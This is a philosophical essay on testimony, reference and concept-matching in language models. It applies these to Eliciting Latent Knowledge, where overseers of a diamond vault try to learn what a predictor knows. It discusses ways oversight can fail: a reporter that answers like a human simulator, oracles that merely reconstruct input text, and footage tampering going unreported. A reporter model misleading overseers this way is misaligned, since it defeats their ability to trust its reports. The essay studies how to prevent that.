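To learn from what someone says, a hearer has to understand it, and it has to be true. People rely on testimony for nearly everything they know, including their own dates of birth. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought they were entitled to because they had learned from experience that what people say usually matches the facts. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in his 1992 book *Testimony* that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of what she has been told, and that most of this supposed experience consists of other people's reports.

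Coady thought he could show that testimony must be generally reliable without counting successes. He imagined visitors who come across a community of Martians and try to interpret their language. His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* connects with Davidson's principle of charity, goes roughly like this:

1. Visitors can work out what the Martians' words mean only by matching what they say to what is going on around them.
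2. If the Martians' apparent reports were mostly false, there would be no match, and the visitors would have no reason to think that the Martians were reporting anything.
3. So wherever there is a practice of making reports that others can understand, most of the reports are true.

Understanding people probably does not by itself give us a reason to believe them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* discusses the philosopher Peter Graham's example of a community of honest people who understand one another perfectly well, but whose memory or perception is so poor that their reports about anything beyond their immediate surroundings are mostly wrong. *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* describes another community, which habitually lies to outsiders about its religion. Visiting anthropologists understand the stories easily and mistakenly believe them.

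Both examples depend on the same gap. Interpretation requires people to be mostly right about what is in plain view, and perhaps honest about it, but hearers need testimony least on those matters. Davidson himself described the beliefs that everyone shares as too dull to notice. People seldom bother to tell each other that the earth exists. Testimony is usually about things the hearer doesn't already know, and charity doesn't guarantee that the speaker is right or honest about those.

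The more modest explanation is that people have learned, roughly as Hume described, that testimony is usually safe under familiar conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several. People get most of their beliefs from reliable sources, such as sight and memory. They seldom gain by lying to a stranger who asks for directions, and liars risk their reputation. Hearers reject wildly implausible reports, such as snow in Miami Beach, so speakers rarely make them. People also test many reports by acting on them, and travellers would have stopped asking strangers for directions if the answers were usually wrong.

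Elizabeth Fricker thinks a hearer should always be assessing whether the speaker is trustworthy, and that anything less is gullible. Nobody could investigate every speaker, but she may mean only that hearers should be ready to notice signs of dishonesty or confusion. Most adults already do this, though the people they are judging are much like themselves. Richard Foley uses this similarity to argue that anyone who trusts her own faculties, and has reason to think other people's are broadly similar, should to some extent trust theirs too.

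A listener may not gain knowledge even from a true and sincere report. Fred Dretske imagined a wine expert who can reliably recognise a Medoc and knows that Medocs are from Bordeaux, but wrongly believes that Chianti is too. While drinking a Medoc with a novice, he tells her correctly that it is a Bordeaux. Dretske thought that the expert knows this but the novice doesn't learn it from him, because he would have said the same about a Chianti. Coady and others dispute the theory of knowledge behind this verdict. Still, someone who wants to find out whether a wine is from Bordeaux should look for an informant who would have answered differently if it were not, just as the overseers of the vault want a reporter whose answer would change if the diamond were gone.

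### The conditions

People can do without some of these supports some of the time. Historians understand letters from people they can no longer question, and friends gossip about people they have never met. But someone who lacked all of them would have little hope of understanding anyone. Two people are likely to understand each other well enough if:

- they find the same things similar, and so extend words to new cases in the same way;
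- each is mostly right about what is in plain view, and the other can assume so;
- their words are connected to the same things, either directly or through other people who know more;
- they share some vocabulary that does not depend on either one's point of view;
- each can question and correct the other;
- they act together, with compatible aims, and can tell when they have failed.

To learn from what the other person says, a hearer also needs that person to be:

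- in a position to know, so that the answer would have been different if the facts had been;
- honest, or at least unlikely to gain by lying.

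## How much of what supports human understanding holds for current AI models?

People understand one another partly because their words are connected to the same things, and partly because they judge the same things to be similar. Large language models learn words by predicting the next piece of text in human writing, so they may have both advantages. However, a model can process many sentences about diamonds without any contact with a diamond. Since people match one another imperfectly, a fair test should compare how closely a model matches a person with how closely people match each other.

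### Do models inherit what words refer to?

Suppose some ants crossing a patch of sand leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about anyone. Now suppose Luke, who has just started a logic class, reads that sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend. His text is about Peano, even though it is false because Kurt Gödel proved this. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, used these two cases to ask whether a model's sentences are more like the ants' trail or Luke's text.

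If Kripke and Putnam are right about names, Luke can refer to Peano without having met him. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better, but he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained only on text has never seen or touched anything, which is the obvious reason for comparing it to the ants. But its training text has the same history as Luke's use of the name, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model could inherit what its words refer to, even if it has no access to that history.

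On this view, the question is whether a model belongs to the speech community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Models do converse in an ordinary way. Membership might also require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but models learn connections between words better than anything else. A harder objection is that speakers must intend to use a word as their community does. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without having any idea of a speech community. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he had joined the community.

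Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a sentence has a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about the equipment, but what she said still seems false, apparently because she meant the animal. Kripke himself held that borrowing a name's reference requires an intention. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the old reference.

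A speaker's intentions may be implicit. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and what she means by "bat" depends on which concept led her to speak. They think a model has nothing comparable, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the vector a model looks up first, but its later layers adjust that vector to the surrounding words, so "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Their argument doesn't settle whether these differences work like Sita's two concepts, but researchers can investigate this.

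They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on its texts might end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, so the weights don't seem sensitive to what the words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this. They discuss Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the stuff in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both believe the same things about what they call "water", yet their words refer to different stuff. If a person's beliefs don't settle what her words refer to, a model's weights need not settle what its words refer to either.

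Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), calling it wrong-headed to look for reference in a system's internal computations. They propose that a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name "Muhammad". If a famous boxer is the main source of that name in the training text, a bank's chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. The obvious fix is to count the customer's own records as a source too, but then training alone no longer determines what the system refers to.

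Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views into five positions and adds his own.

| Position | Meaning from relations between words? | Reference to things? | What connects the words to things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Nothing |
| Inference only | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Structure | Yes | Yes | The model's internal structure resembles that of what it represents |
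| History | Yes | Yes | A chain of communication leads back to the things |
| Feedback | Yes | For chatbots only | People respond to what the chatbot outputs |
| Structure and history | Yes | Yes | Both structure and chains of communication |

Mandelkern and Linzen hold the history view, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye are close to "syntax only". Søgaard defends the combination of structure and history. He thinks history is the natural explanation for names and structure for colours. History alone seems too permissive to him, because a badly trained model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same link to human writers as a good one. He rejects the feedback view because two models could have exactly the same parameters even though only one was trained with human feedback, and it seems absurd to him that only that one would understand language. This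 objection is weaker, since people on Earth and Twin Earth can also be alike in their beliefs and still refer to different things.

Models also learn from many communities at once. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and a model's training text contains both uses. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could make a model's reference quite indeterminate, but they point out that people also belong to several communities, though fewer, which makes this a difference of degree.

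Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think people should stop asking models questions. They hold that readers give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model outputs that a bat is a mammal that can fly, she naturally takes "bat" to mean the animal, since on any other reading the answer would be irrelevant and false. She can gain knowledge this way even though there was no speaker's meaning for her to get right. They leave open how this works if it isn't testimony.

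This concession matters a great deal for ELK. An overseer who wants to know whether the diamond is there can find out if the reporter's output, read as ordinary English, changes when the diamond goes missing. We learn the temperature from a thermometer in the same way, though it doesn't intend anything. So someone could accept the argument that machine outputs are meaningless and still have no objection to training a reporter.

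Inherited reference helps less with the predictor, because its internal states don't come from human writing as a reporter's word "diamond" does. If those states are about diamonds, it is because of their connection to the camera or how they relate to each other.

### Do models find the same things alike?

People share standards of similarity, which explains why a child who has learned "red" from tomatoes will apply it to lobsters. The most direct comparison of people's standards with a model's is dated, because it used the 2023 version of GPT-4. Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, showed 426 people with typical colour vision pairs drawn from 93 colours. They asked them to rate how different the two colours in each pair looked, from 0 to 7. They also asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, given as hex codes, the six-character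 codes that web designers use for colours.

They then tried to match the model's colours with the people's using only the ratings, without the labels. Let Dᵢⱼ be the average difference people reported between colours i and j, and let D′ₖₗ be the model's rating for colours k and l. The method looks for the matching Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where Γᵢₖ is the weight it puts on pairing the people's colour i with the model's colour k. The total is small when colours that look far apart to people are paired with colours that the model rates as far apart.

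The researchers looked at the labels only after the method had paired the colours. It had paired 85 of the 93 correctly for GPT-4 and 11 for the older GPT-3.5, where chance would give about 1. It paired only 4 correctly for LAB, a standard way of calculating colour differences, although LAB's ratings correlated with people's nearly as well as GPT-4's did (0.71 against 0.77). Correlation can therefore miss a large difference in structure.

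The study also compared people with typical colour vision to 257 participants with red-green colour blindness, and the method matched only 7 of the 93 colours between the two groups. By this measure, GPT-4's ratings were far closer than colour-blind people's to those of people with typical vision. Yet colour-blind people have no general difficulty talking to everyone else, so even a serious mismatch in one area need not prevent understanding. The result is limited because the ratings were group averages and because Kawakita and colleagues could test only GPT-4's answers, not the internal states behind them.

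Later studies have covered more of language and found a looser match. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared 77 models with people's similarity judgements about sets of three objects. The number of values a model used to represent its input predicted a close match better than its overall size did. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models came closer to people's ratings of words on ten dimensions of meaning. But size explained only about 16% of the variation, and the improvement was uneven across the dimensions.

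*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models interpret sentences. As a human baseline, different groups of people correlated with one another at 0.95 to 1.00. Correlations for models were consistently lower, and in the second of the paper's two studies they were 0.55 to 0.75 on sarcasm and Gen Z slang.

Models may not be as far behind people as this makes them seem, because the human baseline uses averages, which hide disagreement between individuals. Marti and colleagues found such disagreement over whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. If 60% of a population would choose the penguin, two large groups will both report about 60%, but two people picked at random will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A single person might well fall short of 0.95 too. It would be fairer to compare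 one model with one person, and then one person with another.

### Do models come to resemble one another?

Quine's linguist could watch a rabbit together with the man whose language she was translating. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate between two models' embeddings without any such shared object. Embeddings are the vectors that a model produces to represent whole pieces of text, and two models usually give the same text quite unrelated vectors. The researchers used a million vectors from each model, made the two sets from different texts, and gave the network no matched pairs.

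The training had three main requirements. A second network trained to tell translated vectors from real ones should be unable to do so. A vector translated there and back should return to where it started. Texts that were close together before translation should stay close together afterwards. In the main test, the translated vector was nearer to the correct one than to any of about 8,000 alternatives in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Untranslated vectors never matched when the models had different architectures.

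The method was less reliable on medical records, where success ranged from 1% to 100%, and with CLIP, a model trained partly on images, where it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. Even so, the main result is striking evidence that models can share enough structure for a translator to match them without a dictionary. The result is less surprising given that all these models learned from human text, and it compares machines only with each other.

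Jha and colleagues presented it as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. One of their measures was neighbour overlap. For each captioned image, take the k nearest images according to a vision model and the k nearest captions according to a language model, and count how many items appear in both lists. With n images, the score is

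s = (1/nk) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ|,

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two lists for image i. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated models score about k/n.

Several groups tested the hypothesis in 2026 and disagreed about how much of it holds. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, noticed that large models can get high similarity scores by chance, because greater width raises some scores and greater depth gives more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They shuffled the captions to see how high each score would go with no real relationship, and corrected for that. The correction reduced the correlation between language ability and the similarity of the models' overall geometry from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which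 things are close together, but not in the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted even this. The original test used only 1,024 images, so an item's ten nearest neighbours might not be very close to it. When they searched among 15 million images, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 after similar enlargements. In a larger set, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make. If the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stays stable, which suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

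Some of the resemblance between models may have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to each other than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. But Gröger and colleagues showed that the measure of overall geometry used for these scores can rise by chance, so the comparison needs some care.

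You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argued that convergence is not only local. They linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length. They found that better models shared more of these links, even after correction, but that the lengths of the links matched much less closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeated the local one. They also argued that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues could remove a real trend. They regard global convergence as an open question and think the studies conflict largely because some apply much stricter tests of agreement than others.

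Shared broad categories might be enough to ask whether there is a diamond in the vault, but perhaps not whether it is real or a very good fake.

### What matching structures cannot settle

Suppose a future study finds a perfect match between Ann's concepts and a model's, so that every state of hers has exactly one counterpart. Putnam could still reinterpret her diamond concept as referring to the egg, her egg concept as referring to the camera, and so on. If he reinterprets the model's states in the same way, the match remains perfect. We therefore can't conclude from the match that either Ann or the model has a concept of diamonds.

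Søgaard considers an older version of this objection, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Like Putnam's argument, it assumes that we are free to choose the relations. Søgaard replies that researchers lack this freedom because the measure of distance between a model's vectors is fixed. This is a good reply for matches between two sets of vectors, since the distance measure is fixed for both. Søgaard calls such a match "weak" reference because it connects a model's representations only to other representations, such as those of images. For "strong" reference, to the world itself, somebody still has to say which relations among things count. Lewis tried to do this by appealing to natural groupings.

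*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for determining what a representation is about. It recommends studying what a representation contributes to the whole system. That could help distinguish a state that tracks diamonds from one that tracks anything that looks like a diamond on camera, though Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes one of these uses correct. The sceptic could also point out that the colour study tested only 93 colours, and that a perfect match on those is compatible with any difference on the rest.

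So matching structure shows only that machines are not much worse placed than people, whose concepts also match imperfectly and whose words can be reinterpreted in the same ways. It does not answer Putnam's or Kripke's arguments.

### When is an internal state a belief?

A model that processes a detective story has to represent the murder in some way, but nobody would conclude that it believes there was one. To find out what a predictor believes, rather than what it merely represents, engineers need a way to tell the difference. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like:

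- **Accuracy:** it is generally right about matters on which the model has good information.
- **Coherence:** it fits with related states, so that a model does not represent both that the diamond is there and that it is gone.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model's behaviour depends on it.

People meet these standards imperfectly. They contradict themselves, and some are more careful about money than about history, but nobody infers that they have no beliefs. Use is probably easier to test in a machine than in a person, because engineers can change the state and rerun the model to see what difference it makes.

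Herrmann and Levinstein warn against relying on any of the standards alone. A language model might have a state that tracks what most people would say about a question. On ordinary questions this state would be accurate and fairly coherent, and the model would use it constantly to predict what people write. But it would be the wrong state for an overseer to read, because it is wrong wherever people are wrong. The fourth standard, use, works better in the vault case. The SmartVault's predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly, but it has no obvious use for an onlooker's opinion.

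The four standards don't remove the indeterminacy that Darmstadter described, because two different ways of assigning beliefs to a model might both do well on all of them. But this could equally happen with a person.

### Asking one model about another

The activation oracle may be the closest thing so far to a working reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In one example, the other model plays Taboo and has to get a user to guess the word "tree" without using it. An oracle that receives its activations can identify both the aim of the game and the secret word. Even narrowly trained oracles could do well on tasks very different from those in their training, and more varied training improved them further.

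*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with such tests. An oracle might use the activations only to reconstruct the text the other model was processing, then answer as any reader of that text would. It could get full marks without revealing anything the other model had worked out for itself. This is very close to the human simulator, which also answers from what an observer could see. The problem is less likely in the Taboo example because the secret word never appears in the conversation, though a reader could guess it from good enough clues. The paper improves the training data and gives the oracle activations from several layers. According to the paper, however, the largest gains are likely to come from a better basic training task, which nobody has yet found.

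Nobody can question a friend's brain in this way, so machines have an advantage over people here. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the oracle's answer is another piece of English, which the overseer has to interpret and decide whether to believe. Rapaport gave the same reason for doubting that looking inside a speaker's head would be enough.

### Questions, corrections and checks

The remaining conditions are easier for a model to meet, at least on everyday subjects. A model trained on human text has learned the impersonal vocabulary of dates and addresses. Søgaard cites a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models also represent space and time internally.

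Consistency is more of a problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model can give a true answer to a question one time and a false answer the next. Part of the cause is a setting that makes the choice of each word somewhat random, and engineers can reduce this randomness. People are also inconsistent. Marti and colleagues' participants sometimes changed their answers when a question was repeated.

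People can also question and correct a chatbot. According to Søgaard, the philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks this is why chatbots can share our concepts. In his view, they depend on what people tell them, and are disposed to stop calling something an elm if they learn that experts don't. Søgaard replies that training on experts' writing can have the same effect without conversation. Conversation also lets an overseer ask what an answer meant, as she would with a person.

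She can often act on the answer as well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example of someone who asks how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. A traveller who takes the F train to West 4th Street will soon discover if the reply was wrong, whether it came from Sita or from a model. But people trust a stranger's directions partly because the stranger has nothing to gain by misleading them, and whether the same is true of a model depends on which answers its training rewarded.

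## Could a machine's concepts be too different for the comparison to hold?

Language models learn from human writing, which is a reason to expect their concepts to be roughly like people's. The SmartVault's predictor learns from camera footage, so its concepts may be very different. A critic could therefore drop the arguments of Quine, Putnam and Kripke, agree that people usually understand one another, and still argue that the predictor's concepts are too different from human ones to translate.

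### Finer, cross-cutting and missing concepts

The overseers want to know whether the diamond is in the vault. Suppose the pedestal holds a clean diamond, a dusty diamond, a clean glass fake or nothing, each equally likely. Two possible machine concepts would sort these situations as follows.

| What is on the pedestal | Is the diamond in the vault? | A finer concept | A cross-cutting concept |
|---|---|---|---|
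| Clean diamond | Yes | Type 1 | Sparkles |
| Dusty diamond | Yes | Type 2 | Does not sparkle |
| Clean fake | No | Type 3 | Sparkles |
| Nothing | No | Type 4 | Does not sparkle |

A machine's concept is finer than ours if it draws every distinction that ours draws, and more. Let h(s) be the human answer in situation s, and let m(s) be the machine's classification of it. If m(s) = m(s′) always implies h(s) = h(s′), then there is a translation t such that h(s) = t(m(s)) for every s. The translation is short if, for example, the machine's types 1 and 2 mean yes and its other types mean no. For a predictor that tracks every atom, it could be extremely long. People already cope with small mismatches like this, since "jade" covers two minerals that a chemist can tell apart.

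A concept cuts across ours if it groups things that we separate and separates things that we group. Learning that the object on the pedestal sparkles leaves the odds that it is diamond rather than glass at fifty-fifty, so we can't answer the question from this concept alone. But if the predictor also tracks how well the object conducts heat, we can recover the answer, because diamond conducts heat far better than glass. The predictor would then contain the answer without having any single state for diamonds.

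A human concept may also have no counterpart in the machine. A predictor that learns only to predict video might have no state, or combination of states, that varies with who legally owns the diamond. The honest answer to a question about ownership is then that the predictor doesn't know. That answer is disappointing, but the question is still well-posed. It is more worrying if the predictor tracks something that affects the diamond's safety but that people have no concept of, as with the alien sociology that Christiano and colleagues imagined. People then wouldn't know how to ask for that knowledge, even though the predictor had it.

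### Too many translations or none

A sceptic about meaning thinks that many conflicting translation manuals fit the predictor, while someone who worries about mismatch thinks that none may fit. Either problem could leave a question without a unique correct answer, but the arguments for them differ. Quine's premises apply even to neighbours who closely resemble each other, whereas an argument from mismatch depends on how far a particular machine differs from people. So the argument from mismatch doesn't prove too much, and a defender of ELK can't answer it by pointing out that people talk to each other successfully.

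Mismatched concepts can also make translation indeterminate. Suppose the overseers insist on translating "sparkles" as either "real diamond" or "fake". Each translation is right in one of the two situations where the state occurs, and there is no reason to prefer either. Here they can avoid the problem by using a longer phrase, such as "a clean diamond or a clean fake". If a concept had no good paraphrase, several bad translations might remain tied for best.

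### Belief as resemblance

In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that we describe other people's beliefs by comparing them with ourselves. On his account, a speaker who says that a witness believes the diamond is gone means, roughly, that the witness is in a state similar to the one that would lie behind the speaker's own words if the speaker sincerely said "The diamond is gone". Similarity is a matter of degree, so the claim is clear enough when the witness is much like the speaker, but it becomes less clear what would make the claim true as the subject becomes stranger.

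Stich's best-known example is Mrs T, an elderly woman who is losing her memory. She still says "McKinley was assassinated", but she can no longer say whether he is alive or dead. Stich thought she had clearly stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated, though it would be hard to name the day she stopped.

If Stich is right, "the diamond is gone" could describe a witness's belief clearly and the predictor's hardly at all. The sceptical arguments might then succeed against machines but fail against people, which would break the parity between them. But Mrs T is human, so people's beliefs can be hard to describe too. The comparison also depends on the kind of similarity we look for. Stich distinguished similarity in a state's causes and effects, in the surrounding beliefs, and in what the concepts refer to. The predictor may share almost none of a witness's surrounding beliefs, but an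 overseer can accept that if the predictor has a state that changes when the diamond leaves.

Chalmers thinks it would be chauvinistic to make having a belief depend on details of human psychology, because Martians who seemed to have beliefs might then turn out not to. He doubts that the ordinary word "belief" is so narrow. Even if it is, AI systems could still have attitudes in his generalised sense. The contents of these attitudes need not resemble sentences, since a mouse's map-like representation of places would count. He still expects an AI system, however unlike us, to act in ways that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true, because he thinks this is part of what it is to have beliefs and goals.

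This allows engineers to say that the predictor represents something, whether or not it resembles a person, but they still need to state in a sentence what it represents. Chalmers accepts that our language may be unable to express some of a machine's attitudes, and suggests inventing notation to capture them as well as possible. That might satisfy a scientist, but an overseer who can't read the notation still won't know whether to approve the plan.

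### Translators without a shared human nature

Quine's linguist can begin work only if she recognises when a speaker is agreeing, asking or showing surprise. Jaakko Hintikka and Hans-Johann Glock objected that she can do this because she is human too. If she may rely on what she knows about people at this stage, she may also rely on it later to reject "undetached rabbit part" as a translation, since people generally talk about whole things. Translation is then much more determinate than Quine claimed, and he can't avoid this result by denying her that knowledge, because she couldn't start without it.

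In his 2014 Hungarian essay *Egy még radikálisabb fordítás* ("An Even More Radical Translation"), Kapelner replies that a linguist without this help simply has more to translate. He imagines her on another planet, where she has to interpret the inhabitants' behaviour before she can attempt their language.

His model for this work is an anthropologist's example from northern Nigeria, where a man shakes his fist when he meets someone. The gesture looks like a threat, but nobody shakes a spear, and the other man shakes his fist back and starts a conversation, so it is probably a greeting. The linguist on the alien planet has to interpret all the surrounding behaviour in the same way, without human instincts to suggest a first guess. She also has to attribute beliefs and desires, because running away shows fear only if the creature thinks it is in danger. Kapelner cites the philosopher Daniel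 Dennett, who expected that no interpretation of anyone's beliefs would work perfectly and that two rival ones might work about equally well.

Kapelner concludes that rival manuals could differ even on which behaviour expresses a meaning. Suppose two aliens are travelling together. One notices danger and emits a signal, and both turn back. The signal might be a warning, an involuntary cry, or a ritual like throwing salt over one's shoulder. If the linguist already thinks the aliens look after each other, she will probably call it a warning. But she could only have learned that they look after each other by interpreting similar behaviour.

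The essay assumes Quine's framework and argues that anyone who accepts his reasons for thinking that human sentences are indeterminate should accept similar reasons about alien behaviour. It leaves open whether this wider indeterminacy also affects ordinary human conversation. So it doesn't refute what Hintikka and Glock say about people. If they are right that shared human nature fixes what people mean, Quine's argument could still hold for the aliens even if it fails for humans.

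The SmartVault's engineers have some advantages over the linguist studying aliens. She has only behaviour to go on, while they can read the predictor's internal states and know exactly what its training rewarded. They don't have to guess which outputs are meant as answers, because they built the reporter to produce them. But they have less to go on when it comes to desires. Dennett thought an interpreter could safely assume that any rational agent wants survival, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and wants to avoid pain. Kapelner wonders whether such rules force a human outlook on the aliens, and the rules would be no use for a network whose training rewards only accurate video predictions.

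### Concepts that nobody could grasp

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that parts of reality may be permanently beyond human understanding. The New York Review of Books compared our position to that of a dog, which cannot understand calculus. We may likewise be unable to grasp the concepts that a more advanced physics requires. *Nagel on Mind and Consciousness* calls his view "radical realism" and says it goes beyond the familiar admission that our present picture of the world could be wrong, because we might also be unable to understand its replacement.

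Nagel argued against the idea that whatever exists must be something people could conceive. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* calls this the conceivability thesis, and states it in terms of what "one of us" could conceive, meaning someone whose mental capacities are not much better or worse than Nagel's own. Nagel compared us with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They could never understand much of what we know about the world, and a cleverer species might know things that we could never understand.

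This seems plausible, and a predictor that forecasts events far better than any person might well use such concepts. But it is less damaging to ELK than it seems. A physicist can tell a nine-year-old whether there is a diamond in a box, even if no nine-year-old could follow the physicist's work. Advanced concepts cause difficulty when the child asks a question that her own concepts handle badly. If she asks whether the diamond is safe, the physicist may know of a danger that the child's idea of safety doesn't cover, and neither "yes" nor "no" will tell her what she needs to know.

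### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable belief?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we cannot make sense of the idea of a completely untranslatable language. He noticed that people who describe alien ways of thinking always do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, held that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. Davidson also thought that talk of different points of view makes sense only if they can be plotted on a common system of coordinates, which would make them comparable.

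A quick argument for Davidson's conclusion is that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity in our language is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson thought this was true but refused to rely on it, because without further support it just makes translatability part of the definition of a language. He looked for that support in the connection between speech and belief. A speaker who asserts something must intentionally represent herself as believing it. It seems unlikely that anyone could identify such detailed beliefs and intentions without translating her words. So if we can't translate her words, we have little reason to attribute the beliefs to her, and therefore little reason to think she is speaking. Davidson admitted that the case would remain obscure until someone explained this connection better.

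Davidson also considered whether small differences might add up. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him. Engineers who rely on one model to explain a much stranger one should have the same doubt.

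According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, the consequence is that if other people's concepts or beliefs differed radically from ours, we could never tell. Nagel regarded Davidson as an idealist for views like this, which seem to limit what exists to what people could recognise. A radically different mind might exist even if we would never be entitled to say so.

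Davidson's claim about evidence is also doubtful when applied to machines. If a network predicted the vault's footage better than any team of physicists, that would be a good reason to think its states carry information about the vault, even if nobody had translated any of them. Davidson could deny that this information amounts to belief, but the overseers would still want it.

### Setting aside the unclear cases

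Davidson's argument does rule out the view that the predictor definitely knows about the theft but that its knowledge is wholly untranslatable. Anyone who says it knows about the theft presumably has a reason, such as having found an internal state that changes when a theft is coming and affects what the predictor predicts. Linking that state to thefts already translates part of what the predictor knows.

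The argument helps much less if nobody can find such a state. On Davidson's view, we would then have no grounds for attributing knowledge, so there would be nothing to elicit and ELK would not have failed. This might be a correct use of the word "knowledge", but the overseers would still have lost a diamond.

Proponents of ELK put off the cases that are hardest to classify. When Christiano and colleagues look for cases that defeat a training method, they want a question that is unambiguously about something in the world. That thing should have observable effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the model's computation should also track it, and this should improve the model's score. They don't present these conditions as a definition of knowledge, and they don't expect to have a formal one until someone solves the problem. For now they rely on human judgement. Arguments that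 ELK is impossible often depend on borderline cases, where it is not clear that the model knows the answer.

These conditions exclude missing concepts from the start, because a feature that tracks the diamond is already a counterpart to our concept of it. To that extent the proponents are doing what Davidson did. But their conditions don't mention translation, and engineers can investigate whether a network uses information about a theft to predict video, for example by altering a feature and seeing whether the predictions get worse. Starting with the clear cases is also sensible while training methods still fail in them, but solving those cases would not show that no theft could go unreported in the others.

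Suppose the predictor has a state for "someone will replace the footage with a recording", and this state covers both thieves and technicians testing the system. The state is useful for predicting video, so the predictor plausibly knows that the footage will be a recording. If nothing in the predictor distinguishes thieves from technicians, it doesn't know whether the diamond is gone. A reporter that answers only questions about the diamond should then answer that it can't tell. But an overseer who thinks to ask about the camera will learn enough to reject the plan.

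### When one concept is recoverable from another

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that her concept can be recovered from another agent's concepts, however strange those are. They start from Quine's point that models can make the same predictions but differ radically internally.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, without observing the variable directly. Let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's. The theorem uses three conditions:

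- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** each agent's latent accounts for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. For Alice, this means that P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A), and the same holds for Bob with B.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, so that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

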